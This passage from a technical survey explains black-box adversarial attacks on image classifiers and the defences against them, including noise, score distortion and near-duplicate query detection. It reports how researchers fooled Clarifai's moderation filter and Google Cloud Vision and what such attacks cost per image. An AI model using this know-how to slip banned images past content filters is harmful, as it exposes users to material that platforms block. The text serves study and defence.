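In each round, the attack uses NES to estimate the gradient of the target's score, which is now visible, and moves the image to raise that score. It then tightens the limit. If a move would push the target out of the returned list, the attack tries shorter moves. If those fail, it loosens the limit slightly and tightens it in smaller steps from then on.

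Ilyas and colleagues tested the strictest version of the attack on Inception-v3, in which the attacker sees only the top label and its score. It succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries. When the attacker could see all the scores, NES succeeded on 99.2% with a median of 11,550 queries, so hiding every score but the top one raised the median about 4.3 times. In the strict version, the image keeps the target label throughout, so a failure means that the attack could not bring the image close enough to the original.

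Starting from a different photograph does not suit few-pixel attacks, because nearly every pixel already differs from the original image and the attack would have to restore almost all of them.

### Measuring how stable a label is

If the service returns no scores, Ilyas and colleagues make a substitute score from labels. They add random noise to the image many times, submit each noisy copy, and measure how often the target class is the top label. This frequency can replace a score because an image near the border of the target's region loses the label under noise more often than an image well inside it.

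If the service returns an ordered list of $k$ labels, the attack gives a noisy copy more credit the higher the target appears in the list. With $\delta_i$ as the random noise, $\mu$ as its largest size and $m$ as the number of copies, the substitute score is

$$\hat S(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(k-\text{rank of the target in }x+\mu\delta_i\Big)$$

The attack then continues as before, starting from a picture of the target class and using $\hat S$ in place of the missing score.

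Each substitute score takes 50 queries. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures with a median of 2.7 million queries, about 54 times as many as the attack that also used the top score. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from using 50 queries per score instead of one.

The substitute score is also imprecise. If 30 of 50 noisy copies get the target label, the estimate is 0.60, with a standard error of about 0.07. A second image might get 35 out of 50 and look better by chance. If all 50 copies of both images get the target label, the attacker can't tell which image is farther from the decision boundary, so the method works only near that boundary.

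The noise in this test changed each value by at most 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. If a service accepts only such files, rounding would erase the noise and make all 50 copies identical. An attacker would then need larger noise, which Ilyas and colleagues did not test in the label-only setting.

### How later attacks use labels more efficiently

The Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time, uses no substitute score. It starts from a misclassified image and takes a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original image. If the new image is still misclassified, the attack takes a small step towards the original and tests again. Near a flat decision boundary, about half of all sideways steps should produce images that are still misclassified, so the attack shortens its steps when the share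 falls well below half.

Given enough queries, this simple walk gets very close to the original. On ImageNet, its typical changes were smaller than those of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on all three networks tested, though larger than those of DeepFool, another white-box attack. But it needs many queries. Guo and colleagues list an average of 123,407 for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, compared with 1,665 for SimBA, which uses scores.

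The Boundary Attack discards every step that crosses back over the border. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those failures as information. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Find the border between the current misclassified image and the original by repeatedly halving the distance between them.
2. Make many small random changes to the image at the border and record which ones leave it misclassified.
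3. Combine the results into an estimate of the gradient, move in that direction, and return to step 1.

If $u_b$ is a random direction and $\phi_b$ is +1 when the changed image is misclassified and −1 when it is not, the basic estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi_b\,u_b$$

The attack starts with $B=100$ directions and uses more in later rounds. The formula resembles the NES estimate, but uses only the sign of each slope. Suppose a two-pixel image has a gradient of (0.3, −0.1) towards misclassification. Steps along (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lead to misclassified images, so the average is (1, 0), which is 18 degrees from the true direction. NES would recover the direction exactly because it weights each step by its slope, and the second slope is twice the first.

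With many random directions, the cosine between this estimate and the true gradient is about 80% of what the exact slopes would give, the same ratio derived earlier for SimBA's equal steps. Each direction takes one query, whereas NES uses two per direction. For the same number of queries, labels at the border would give a slightly more accurate direction than NES does with scores, provided the border is nearly flat and the image lies exactly on it.

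A label-only attacker's greater disadvantage is its starting point. An attacker with scores can start at the original image and move toward the nearest decision boundary, while a label-only attacker starts from a distant image and has to work back toward the original. The table shows the median Euclidean distances from the original that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reached on 100 ImageNet pictures with ResNet-50.

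| Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump, untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack, targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

For comparison, Square Attack stayed within a distance of 5 on over 99% of images with the same type of network, using an average of 616 queries. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump matched white-box attacks with 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but on ImageNet it still performed much worse than they did after 25,000 queries.

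HopSkipJump also needs very fine control of the input. Under a Euclidean limit, the length of each test change is the image's distance from the original divided by the number of input values. For an ImageNet image at a distance of 10, that is an average change of about 0.0000002 per value. The attack would need much larger test changes against a service that accepts only ordinary image files.

Later attacks needed even fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at an approximate distance from the border instead of locating the border along each one. It outperformed four earlier label-only attacks on six ImageNet models.

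Seeing scores still gives an attacker a large advantage. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of targeted attempts within 10,000 queries, while attacks with all the scores succeeded on nearly all. Their own adaptation of Square Attack, which uses only the top score, succeeded on more than 30%. Like Ilyas and colleagues' attack, it starts from an image of the target class. Suya and colleagues expect that better use of the top score could raise the success rate considerably.

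### Attacks on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Brendel and colleagues used the Boundary Attack, which needs only a label, on two Clarifai models, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities. Earlier researchers had attacked Clarifai without querying it, by making adversarial images on a group of substitute models. Ilyas and colleagues report that only 18% of the targeted images from that attack transferred.

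Bhagoji and colleagues attacked Clarifai's filter for explicit images using its scores. They measured random groups of pixel values, as in their laboratory tests, and succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%). Each image took about 200 queries and one minute. Since 200 queries allow only about 100 two-sided measurements, the groups must have been far larger on photographs of ordinary size than the eight values used in the laboratory.

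They also show an attack on Clarifai's content moderation model. The original picture of a syringe and a white drug had a score of 1.0 for "drug". After 197 queries, the model labelled the altered picture "safe" with a score of 0.67, although a person could still easily see the drug. Each pixel value changed by at most 16/255, or about 0.06.

These results show that the attack can work on a commercial model whose training data the attacker has never seen. They are weaker evidence of how often it works. With 20 successes out of 21, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to nearly 100%. That range assumes randomly chosen images, but Bhagoji and colleagues selected theirs. A two-class filter is also an easy target, because any fall in one score raises the other.

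Ilyas and colleagues made the picture of skiers that Google Cloud Vision labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. They describe this as the first targeted attack on the service, which had thousands of classes, published no list of them, and returned a different number of labels for different pictures. The attacker could still find a usable target by submitting a photograph of a dog and checking that the service returned "dog".

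They show this for one picture and do not say how many queries it took. They also allowed each value to change by 0.1, twice the limit in their tests on Inception-v3. The service added a dog to its description of the altered picture but still returned the labels "snow", "winter" and "ice".

Guo and colleagues ran a larger test on the same service, using SimBA on 50 random pictures. A service that returns several labels has no single correct class, so they counted an attack as successful if it removed the original top three labels. At each step, SimBA tried to lower the highest of those three scores. It succeeded on about 70% of the pictures within 5,000 queries, while a label-only attack succeeded on 25%. With a sample of 50 pictures, SimBA's true success rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 82%.

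In one example, the attack removed the camera labels from a picture of camera equipment and raised the scores for "gun" and "weapon" to 94% each. The original picture had already scored 61% and 53% for those labels, respectively, so the attack strengthened an existing mistake. Removing the top three labels can therefore be easier than making the service produce an entirely new one.

The BASES attack, which starts from substitute models, had a higher success rate on Google Cloud Vision, but that rate is based on a different definition of success and different images, so the two rates aren't comparable. All of these attacks date from 2017 to 2022, and the providers may have replaced their models since.

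### What the queries cost

In 2018, Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, according to Ilyas and colleagues. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 in 2019, according to Guo and colleagues. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright report that Google allowed 1,800 requests per minute at about that time. The table applies these figures to several attacks, without accounting for the free queries.

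| Attack on one image | Queries | At $2.40 per 1,000 | At $1.50 per 1,000 | Time at 1,800 per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai's filter, all scores | About 200 | $0.48 | $0.30 | 7 seconds |
| SimBA, untargeted | 1,665 | $4.00 | $2.50 | 1 minute |
| NES, targeted, all scores | 11,550 | $27.72 | $17.33 | 6 minutes |
| Ilyas and colleagues, top score only | 49,624 | $119.10 | $74.44 | 28 minutes |
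| Ilyas and colleagues, label only | 2.7 million | $6,480 | $4,050 | 25 hours |
| JSMA-F with measured derivatives, digit | 12,600 | $30.24 | $18.90 | 7 minutes |
| The same on an Inception-v3 picture | 55 million | $132,000 | $82,500 | 21 days |

The NES row and the two below it show medians for the same network, and the JSMA rows show the estimates from the earlier discussion of finite differences. Fooling a classifier once costs anywhere from less than $1 to more than $100,000, depending on the method and the classifier's output.

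Failed attacks can cost as much in total as successful ones. Ilyas and colleagues let NES use up to a million queries per picture, and it failed on 0.8% of the pictures. If every failure used the full million, failures would add an average of 8,000 queries, or $19.20 at Clarifai's price, per picture attempted. An attacker could save most of this by giving up sooner, but would miss some pictures that need a long search.

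An attacker may also be able to target many victims without repeating the work for each one. Bhagoji and colleagues point out that a provider's customers often use the same model. An attacker can open an account with the provider, make an altered image there, and then use it against any website that relies on that model. The website would receive only the finished image.

### Where published tests differ from a real attack

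Suya and colleagues argue that most evaluations measure the wrong resource. Papers usually compare attacks by the number of queries, which makes sense when each query costs money or risks detection. But an attacker with a model in a secure enclave can query it for free and may care only about computing time.

Comparing attacks by number of queries and by computing time can give opposite rankings. Suya and colleagues compared RayS, a simple label-only search, with a label-only attack that uses Bayesian optimisation to calculate which image to try next. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often when both had few queries, but RayS succeeded far more often when both had the same computing time. When all the scores were available, Square Attack beat the Bayesian attack on both measures.

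The same problem affects attacks on substitute models, which researchers usually compare after an equal number of steps. In one pair that Suya and colleagues tested, the attack that looked slightly worse by this measure took about half as long per step and did better when both ran for 30 minutes.

Average query counts don't show how widely images differ. In one test, Square Attack's starting pattern alone fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of pictures, before the attack had used any of the classifier's answers. If an attack averaged 200 queries under those conditions, the remaining pictures would average about 300. SimBA-DCT fooled one network in as few as 36 queries on an easy picture, but about 2.5% of its targeted attempts had still failed after 60,000. An attacker who can choose among many pictures therefore has a much easier task than one who has to alter a particular picture.

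Published tests also tend to assume the attacker knows more than a real service would reveal. Most attacks that use substitute models assume those models were trained on the same kinds of pictures and the same classes as the target. Suya and colleagues think a real attacker is more likely to have many pictures that only partly resemble the target's training data, but they found no attack designed for that situation. They also cite work in which removing the overlap between the attacker's data and the target's greatly reduced success.

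A service may also resize or compress a picture before classifying it, while most tests send the altered values straight to the network. Suppose the service shrinks a picture by averaging blocks of 4 by 4 pixels. Turning one black pixel white then changes the network's input by only 1/16, so a few-pixel attack that ignores the resizing loses most of its effect. Changing every pixel in the block by 0.05 still changes the input by 0.05. Resizing therefore favours patterns that cover many neighbouring pixels, such as Square Attack's squares and SimBA's coarse waves. Guo and colleagues report that transforming the input can disrupt the Boundary Attack, but that restricting the attack to coarse patterns overcomes this defence.

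Easy tests can also make different attacks look alike. Against ordinary networks with a large limit on changes to the input, almost every attack succeeds. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, Suya and colleagues found a gap of about 30 percentage points between the best and worst of the transfer attacks they compared. They recommend testing with targeted attacks, small limits and robust networks, where the choice of method matters.

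### Whether real attackers use these methods

Researchers carried out all the attacks on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision described here, so the attacks show what is possible rather than what criminals do. Suya and colleagues cite a 2023 study of real incidents by Apruzzese and colleagues, which found that attackers prefer effective methods that take little effort and are easy to automate. They care about the total effort, including setup time, and a query count leaves out most of that.

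By this standard, an automated attack that gets a picture past a content filter for 48 cents could be attractive, while one that takes millions of queries would not. But someone who wants to post a banned picture needs other people to recognise it, and doesn't need the change to be invisible. Cropping the picture, covering part of it or adding a border may work just as well as the 48-cent attack, and requires no knowledge of gradients.

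Researchers also disagree about how much is at stake. Bhagoji and colleagues chose content moderation because websites already relied on it and a successful attack could expose people to violent images. Suya and colleagues do not consider image classification a security-critical use. They note that researchers often present image attacks as a guide to attacking malware detectors, but they see little evidence that anyone choosing a method to attack those detectors would rely on image tests.

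## Defences that alter the scores or watch the queries

Every score-based attack relies on receiving the classifier's true scores. A company that sells access to a classifier controls what it returns, so it can interfere with an attack without retraining the network. It can add noise to each picture before classifying it, change the scores before returning them, or refuse to answer a query.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the company usually can't tell an attacker's query from a customer's. Unless it can detect attacks, it has to treat every query the same way, so a useful defence must almost always leave the label unchanged, keep the scores good enough for customers, and add little computation.

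### Random noise on the picture or the logits

Qin and colleagues add fresh random noise to every pixel value of each query, typically 0.01 or 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. When an attacker submits a picture and a slightly changed copy, the difference in scores then comes partly from the change and partly from the noise.

The protection depends mainly on how large the noise is relative to the attacker's test steps. ZOO's steps of 0.0001 are a hundred times smaller than noise of 0.01, so the noise hides their effect. Square Attack, which changes whole patches of pixels by 0.05 or more, is affected much less. An attacker can respond by taking larger steps. Qin and colleagues found that NES hardly ever failed on a CIFAR-10 classifier when its test steps were as large as the noise. But larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate. On Inception-v3, raising NES's steps from 0.01 to 0.05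 increased its failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

A defender can instead add noise to the logits. One published version adds a random number with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit. For the cat photograph that the classifier is less sure of, the cat and dog logits are 2 apart, so this noise lifts "dog" above "cat" in about 8% of queries. Most photographs have larger gaps, and the average loss of accuracy is small. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* reports losses of 0.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on ImageNet with ResNet-50.

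### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can average out random noise by submitting the same picture many times. Suppose a change lowers the cat photograph's margin from 0.730 to 0.684, and the defence adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every margin it returns. The real improvement is 0.046, less than half the noise's standard deviation.

| Answers averaged per picture | Remaining noise in each average | Chance of misjudging the change |
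|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 37% |
| 25 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.06% |

The noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many queries. An attacker who averages 100 answers per picture can test only ten pictures with 1,000 queries.

Noise in the scores would hinder JSMA-F with measured derivatives the most. In the earlier example, raising one pixel by 0.01 changed the dog score by 0.002. Reducing noise of 0.1 to 0.002 by averaging means submitting each picture 2,500 times, or about two million queries for one Jacobian of a handwritten digit.

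Averaging repeated queries doesn't remove a fixed distortion. If the defence always returns 0.70 for the original picture and 0.72 for the improved one, the averages over a hundred queries are also 0.70 and 0.72, and the attacker still rejects a good change. Adding noise to the picture creates a distortion that is partly fixed. The noisy scores average to the score of a slightly blurred version of the classifier, which can differ from the true score however many answers the attacker collects.

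Qin and colleagues tested averaging with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries and noise of 0.02. Averaging ten outputs per picture instead of using one raised Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet from 64.7% to 82.9%. NES's success rate fell slightly, from 23.8% to 21.9%, probably because it could take only a tenth as many steps.

### Random rescaling of the logits

For each query, *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number before softmax turns them into scores. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the label never changes. The table shows the margin for the cat photograph under three possible factors.

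| | Factor 0.5 | Factor 1 (true scores) | Factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.397 | 0.730 | 0.962 |
| After the helpful change | 0.362 | 0.684 | 0.944 |

If the defence draws a factor of 0.5 for the original picture and 2 for the changed one, the margin appears to rise from 0.397 to 0.944, and the attacker discards the change. If it draws the factors the other way round, a change that sets the attack back can look very successful.

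The main experiments drew factors between 0.5 and 10, or between 0.5 and 1,000. In the wider range, 99% of the factors exceed 10, and a factor of 10 already raises the cat score to 0.999999998. With factors that large, the service returns little more than a label. With up to 10,000 queries per picture, Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 59.6% with the narrower range and 48.5% with the wider one. BruSLeAttack, the few-pixel attack that learns from earlier trials, was allowed to change 100 pixels of an ImageNet picture, and its success rate fell from 100% to 46.8% and 37.3%.

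Averaging weakens this defence too, though more slowly than it weakens plain noise. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with the narrower range, Square Attack succeeded on 40.5% of pictures without averaging, 55.5% with ten answers per picture and about 74% with a hundred.

An attacker who sees at least three scores may not need to average. Under softmax, the gap between two log scores equals the gap between their logits times the random factor, so dividing one gap by another cancels the factor. For the cat photograph, the cat–dog gap divided by the cat–fox gap is 2/3, or 0.667, whatever the random factor. After the helpful change it is 1.8/2.9, or 0.621, so the attacker can tell that the change helped. This method fails when a large factor rounds the smaller scores to zero. The attacker then has to resubmit the picture and hope for a smaller factor. The averaging attack in the paper's tests doesn't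 use this ratio, so those tests may overstate the protection against an attacker who sees precise scores for every class.

### Scores shaped to mislead the search

Sizhe Chen and colleagues took a different approach in 2022 with AAA, short for "adversarial attack on attackers". It uses no randomness. It replaces the true margin between the top two logits with a false one, chosen so that progress looks like failure. The simplest version, AAA-linear, divides the possible margins into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses each one. If $L$ is the true margin, the attacker sees

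$$2\left\lfloor\frac{L}{\tau}\right\rfloor\tau+\tau-L$$

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With $\tau=6$, a true margin of 5 appears as 1 and a true margin of 4 appears as 2. The attacker has made progress, but the number has gone up.

An attacker who knows about the trick can keep the changes that raise the margin. A second version, AAA-sine, therefore mixes rising and falling stretches, so that neither raising nor lowering the margin works everywhere. But an attacker can still succeed by alternating, trying to lower the margin until progress stops, then trying to raise it until progress stops, and so on. *Random Logit Scaling* calls this the Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%, although successful attacks then took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

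*Dashed Line Defense* found the same weakness and tries to block both directions at once. It also divides the margins into intervals, but cuts each interval into narrow strips and treats alternate strips differently. For a margin $L$ in an interval that starts at $b$, the attacker sees one of two values:

$$\text{upper: } b+h\tau+(1-h)(L-b)\qquad\text{lower: } b+h\tau-h(L-b)$$

With the paper's settings of $\tau=6$ and $h=0.3$, four steps of real progress look like this:

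| True margin | Strip | Margin the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|
| 4.90 | Upper | 5.23 |
| 4.75 | Lower | 0.38 |
| 4.60 | Upper | 5.02 |
| 4.50 | Lower | 0.45 |

The attacker accepts the second picture because its margin seems to have dropped sharply. Every better picture in the same interval then appears to have a margin above 0.38. The search is stuck unless a single change takes the true margin below zero, where the label flips.

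The paper proves that, for a randomised version of the defence, the ordinary attack's chance of success falls exponentially as the intervals grow relative to the attacker's steps. If the intervals are twelve times as long as the largest change in margin per step, the chance is at most 1 in 2,048. The proof assumes that no single step changes the margin much and that the picture starts with a margin of at least $\tau$. In experiments, the ordinary Square Attack still fooled the defended WideResNet-50 on 27.7% of pictures. That attack takes large steps, so the first assumption probably doesn't hold for it.

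The table compares four versions of Square Attack on this network, each with up to 2,500 queries on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The numbers are the share of pictures on which each version fooled the network.

| Attacker's rule | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep changes that lower the margin | 98.4% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| Alternate between lowering and raising | 94.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
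| Sometimes accept a worse result | 63.6% | 29.2% | 44.2% | 35.2% |
| Accept worse results less often over time | 41.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.1% |

Dashed Line Defense has the best worst-case result, at 39.1%. But the rule that produced this result is a weak attack that fooled only 41.9% of pictures even with no defence, so it probably made little use of the scores. An attack designed for this defence could do better, for example by using the differences among the scores of the classes below the top one. The defence changes only the top class's score, so those differences stay accurate, and none of the four rules uses them.

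### Turning the apparent gradient away from the true one

For each picture, the Gradient Confusion defence works out which false scores would most mislead an attacker. It uses the Jacobian of the logits, the table of derivatives that JSMA-Z needs and a score-based attacker cannot recover. The defender can compute it directly because they have the weights.

By the chain rule, the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels depends on the Jacobian and on how strongly the margin responds to each logit. The defender can't change the Jacobian without changing the network. The response to each logit, however, depends on the scores, so returning different scores changes the gradient that the attacker appears to see. If $f$ is the true margin and $\tilde f$ the false one, the defence looks for scores $\tilde F$ that minimise

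$$\nabla_x f\cdot\nabla_x\tilde f\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_k|F_k-\tilde F_k|\le 0.5$$

The product is most negative when the two gradients point in opposite directions. The limit stops the scores from changing too much, and a final correction keeps the top class the same. For ImageNet, the defence adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save time.

The table shows the tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 1,000 images and at most 1,000 queries for each.

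| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | BruSLeAttack | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% | None |
| Noise on the picture | 80.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% | 1 point |
| Noise on the logits | 64.1% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 0.6 points |
| Random logit scaling | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% | None |
| AAA-sine | 43.4% | 32.1% | 66.8% | 0.1 points |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% | None |

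Adding noise to the image did not hinder BruSLeAttack, which changes only a few pixels. It replaces those pixels entirely, and noise of 0.01 hardly matters next to changes that large.

Square Attack's remaining successes against Gradient Confusion took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 on the undefended network. In most of them, the starting stripes or the first few squares probably fooled the network. False scores can't prevent those successes, because the attacker has hardly used the scores yet.

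Gradient Confusion's lead was smaller on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that classifies ImageNet pictures, where AAA-sine did better against three of the five attacks. Square Attack, for example, succeeded on 26.7% of pictures with AAA-sine and 33.8% with Gradient Confusion.

The explanation of why the defence works is also incomplete. The chance that the attacker misjudges a small random change is the angle between the true and apparent gradients divided by 180 degrees. Over 100 rounds of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 27 degrees, which implies that the attacker misjudges about 15% of changes. That shouldn't stop a search, because the cosine of 27 degrees is 0.89, and NES succeeds with gradient estimates whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.01. Some of the protection must come from an effect that the angle doesn't capture. One possible cause is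 that the defence chooses new scores for every picture, so the scores of two similar pictures can differ for reasons unrelated to either gradient.

The same paper ran two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, averaging ten answers and the Pendulum attack.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine | 21.9% | 40.5% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% | 36.2% |
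| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Gradient Confusion did best, but this is a weak test of it. The defence always gives the same answer to the same picture, so averaging only wastes queries, and the Pendulum attack was built to beat AAA-sine. Averaging and Pendulum both did worse against Gradient Confusion than the plain Square Attack, which reached 33.8%, so 33.8% is the fairer figure for the best attack. An attacker who studied Gradient Confusion as closely as others have studied AAA might well do better.

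### What false scores cost honest users

Random logit scaling, AAA-sine and Gradient Confusion can cause serious problems for customers who rely on the scores. Hospitals, for example, may act only on confident predictions, and some systems treat a small gap between the top two scores as a sign that a picture is unlike anything in the training data. Customers who need only the label are unaffected, except that AAA-sine sometimes reduced accuracy slightly.

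The Gradient Confusion tests measured distortion by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the scores, which can total at most 2. On ImageNet the average was 0.58, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.28 for AAA-sine. For the cat photograph, a distortion of 0.58 could lower the reported score for cat from 0.844 to 0.554 and raise the score for dog from 0.114 to 0.404.

Random logit scaling, by contrast, mostly makes answers look too certain. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the classifier's stated confidence and its actual accuracy rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range of scaling factors. AAA-sine reduced the gap slightly, to 2.2%, because it is partly designed to correct the confidence scores.

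Gradient Confusion also has to compute derivatives for every query. The paper reports about 15% extra running time, which is surprisingly low because a backward pass usually takes more computation than running the network once. Random logit scaling and Dashed Line Defense need only a little arithmetic on the finished scores.

### Spotting near-duplicate queries

A service can also leave its scores unchanged and look for attacks in progress. Ordinary customers rarely send hundreds of nearly identical pictures, but almost every query-based attack does. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) built *Blacklight* to detect this pattern, whichever accounts the queries come from.

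Comparing each new picture with millions of old ones pixel by pixel would take too long, so Blacklight gives each picture a short fingerprint:

1. It rounds every pixel value coarsely, in steps of 50 on the scale from 0 to 255, which erases most tiny changes.
2. It lays the values out in a row and takes every run of 20 neighbouring values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,053 such runs.
3. It turns each run into a number with a secret one-way function, so that nobody outside can predict the result.
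4. It keeps 50 of these numbers as the fingerprint, and flags the picture if more than 25 match those of an earlier one.

Few-pixel attacks are easy to catch this way. Changing 30 separate values affects at most 600 of the 3,053 runs, so about 40 of the 50 numbers should still match. Measuring JSMA's derivatives would be even easier to catch, since it takes hundreds of pictures that each differ from the original in a single pixel.

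Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against two versions of NES, the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and a search-based attack, using four kinds of image. Blacklight detected every attack before it finished. Detection usually took two to seven queries, but it took 19 to 48 for the Boundary Attack, which starts from a distant picture. When the service refused to answer flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Blacklight wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

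The service has to clear its records from time to time, and an attacker could wait for each clearing before continuing. Li and colleagues calculated that with daily clearing, the fastest of their attacks would take about three years. Attackers usually counter random noise by averaging the answers to a repeated query, but the service would easily spot this because the queries are exact copies.

Blacklight and similar detectors are less effective against later attacks that adapt their queries to look less alike. Making the detectors stricter catches more of these attacks but also flags more innocent customers. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes both problems to comparing queries one pair at a time. This comparison can flag a security camera, for instance, because it sends many nearly identical frames.

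*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* also uses changes in the scores over time to distinguish attack queries from camera frames. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores follow a pattern, while the scores of camera frames are expected to vary independently. The detector caught all the attacks in its main tests with false alarms in at most 6% of cases, compared with 42% for an earlier detector. Even 6% could be too many for a busy service that blocks customers automatically.

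### Why the network stays as vulnerable as before

Random logit scaling, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion leave the classifier's label for every picture unchanged. The defended classifier therefore makes the same mistakes as the undefended one, including on every adversarial image. The defences only make adversarial images harder to find by following the scores.

An attacker with white-box access can ignore these defences and compute derivatives from the undefended network. An attacker with a good substitute model can also ignore them, because only the finished image needs to be submitted. Blacklight has nothing to compare that image with unless the attacker has already submitted the original.

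Label-only attacks also get around false scores, as both *Random Logit Scaling* and *Dashed Line Defense* acknowledge. An attacker can ignore the scores, so a service that returns false ones can never be harder to attack than a service that returns only labels. False scores do give honest customers some information beyond the label. But adding noise to the picture can hinder a label-only attack, because it changes labels near the decision boundary. Blacklight detects label-only attacks as readily as score-based ones.

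Adversarial training changes the network itself by training it on adversarial images. This moves the decision boundaries further from ordinary pictures, so fewer adversarial images exist within a given distance. It helps against attackers with any level of access, but it reduces accuracy and requires much more computation during training. It may also protect poorly against kinds of change that the training didn't include.

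Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches and combined them. In these tests, Square Attack could adjust its step size and average up to ten answers.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 98.0% | 74.9% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 93.6% | 88.4% | 73.0% | 89.9% |
| Noise of 0.05, after extra training on noisy pictures | 92.4% | 62.2% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
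| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 50.1% | 61.6% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 87.4% | 27.0% | 58.2% | 61.4% |

On ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points, and Square Attack still succeeded on 84% of pictures. Noise with some extra training worked almost as well against Square Attack and lowered accuracy by less than a third as much. Adversarial training did far better against NES, which succeeded on 28% of pictures, compared with 58% for the noisy network with extra training.

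Combining added noise with adversarial training worked best against Square Attack because an adversarially trained network is less sensitive to noise, so the defender can add more of it without losing much accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest combining Blacklight, a query detector, with adversarial training on images made using other networks, to protect against the transferred images that Blacklight would miss.
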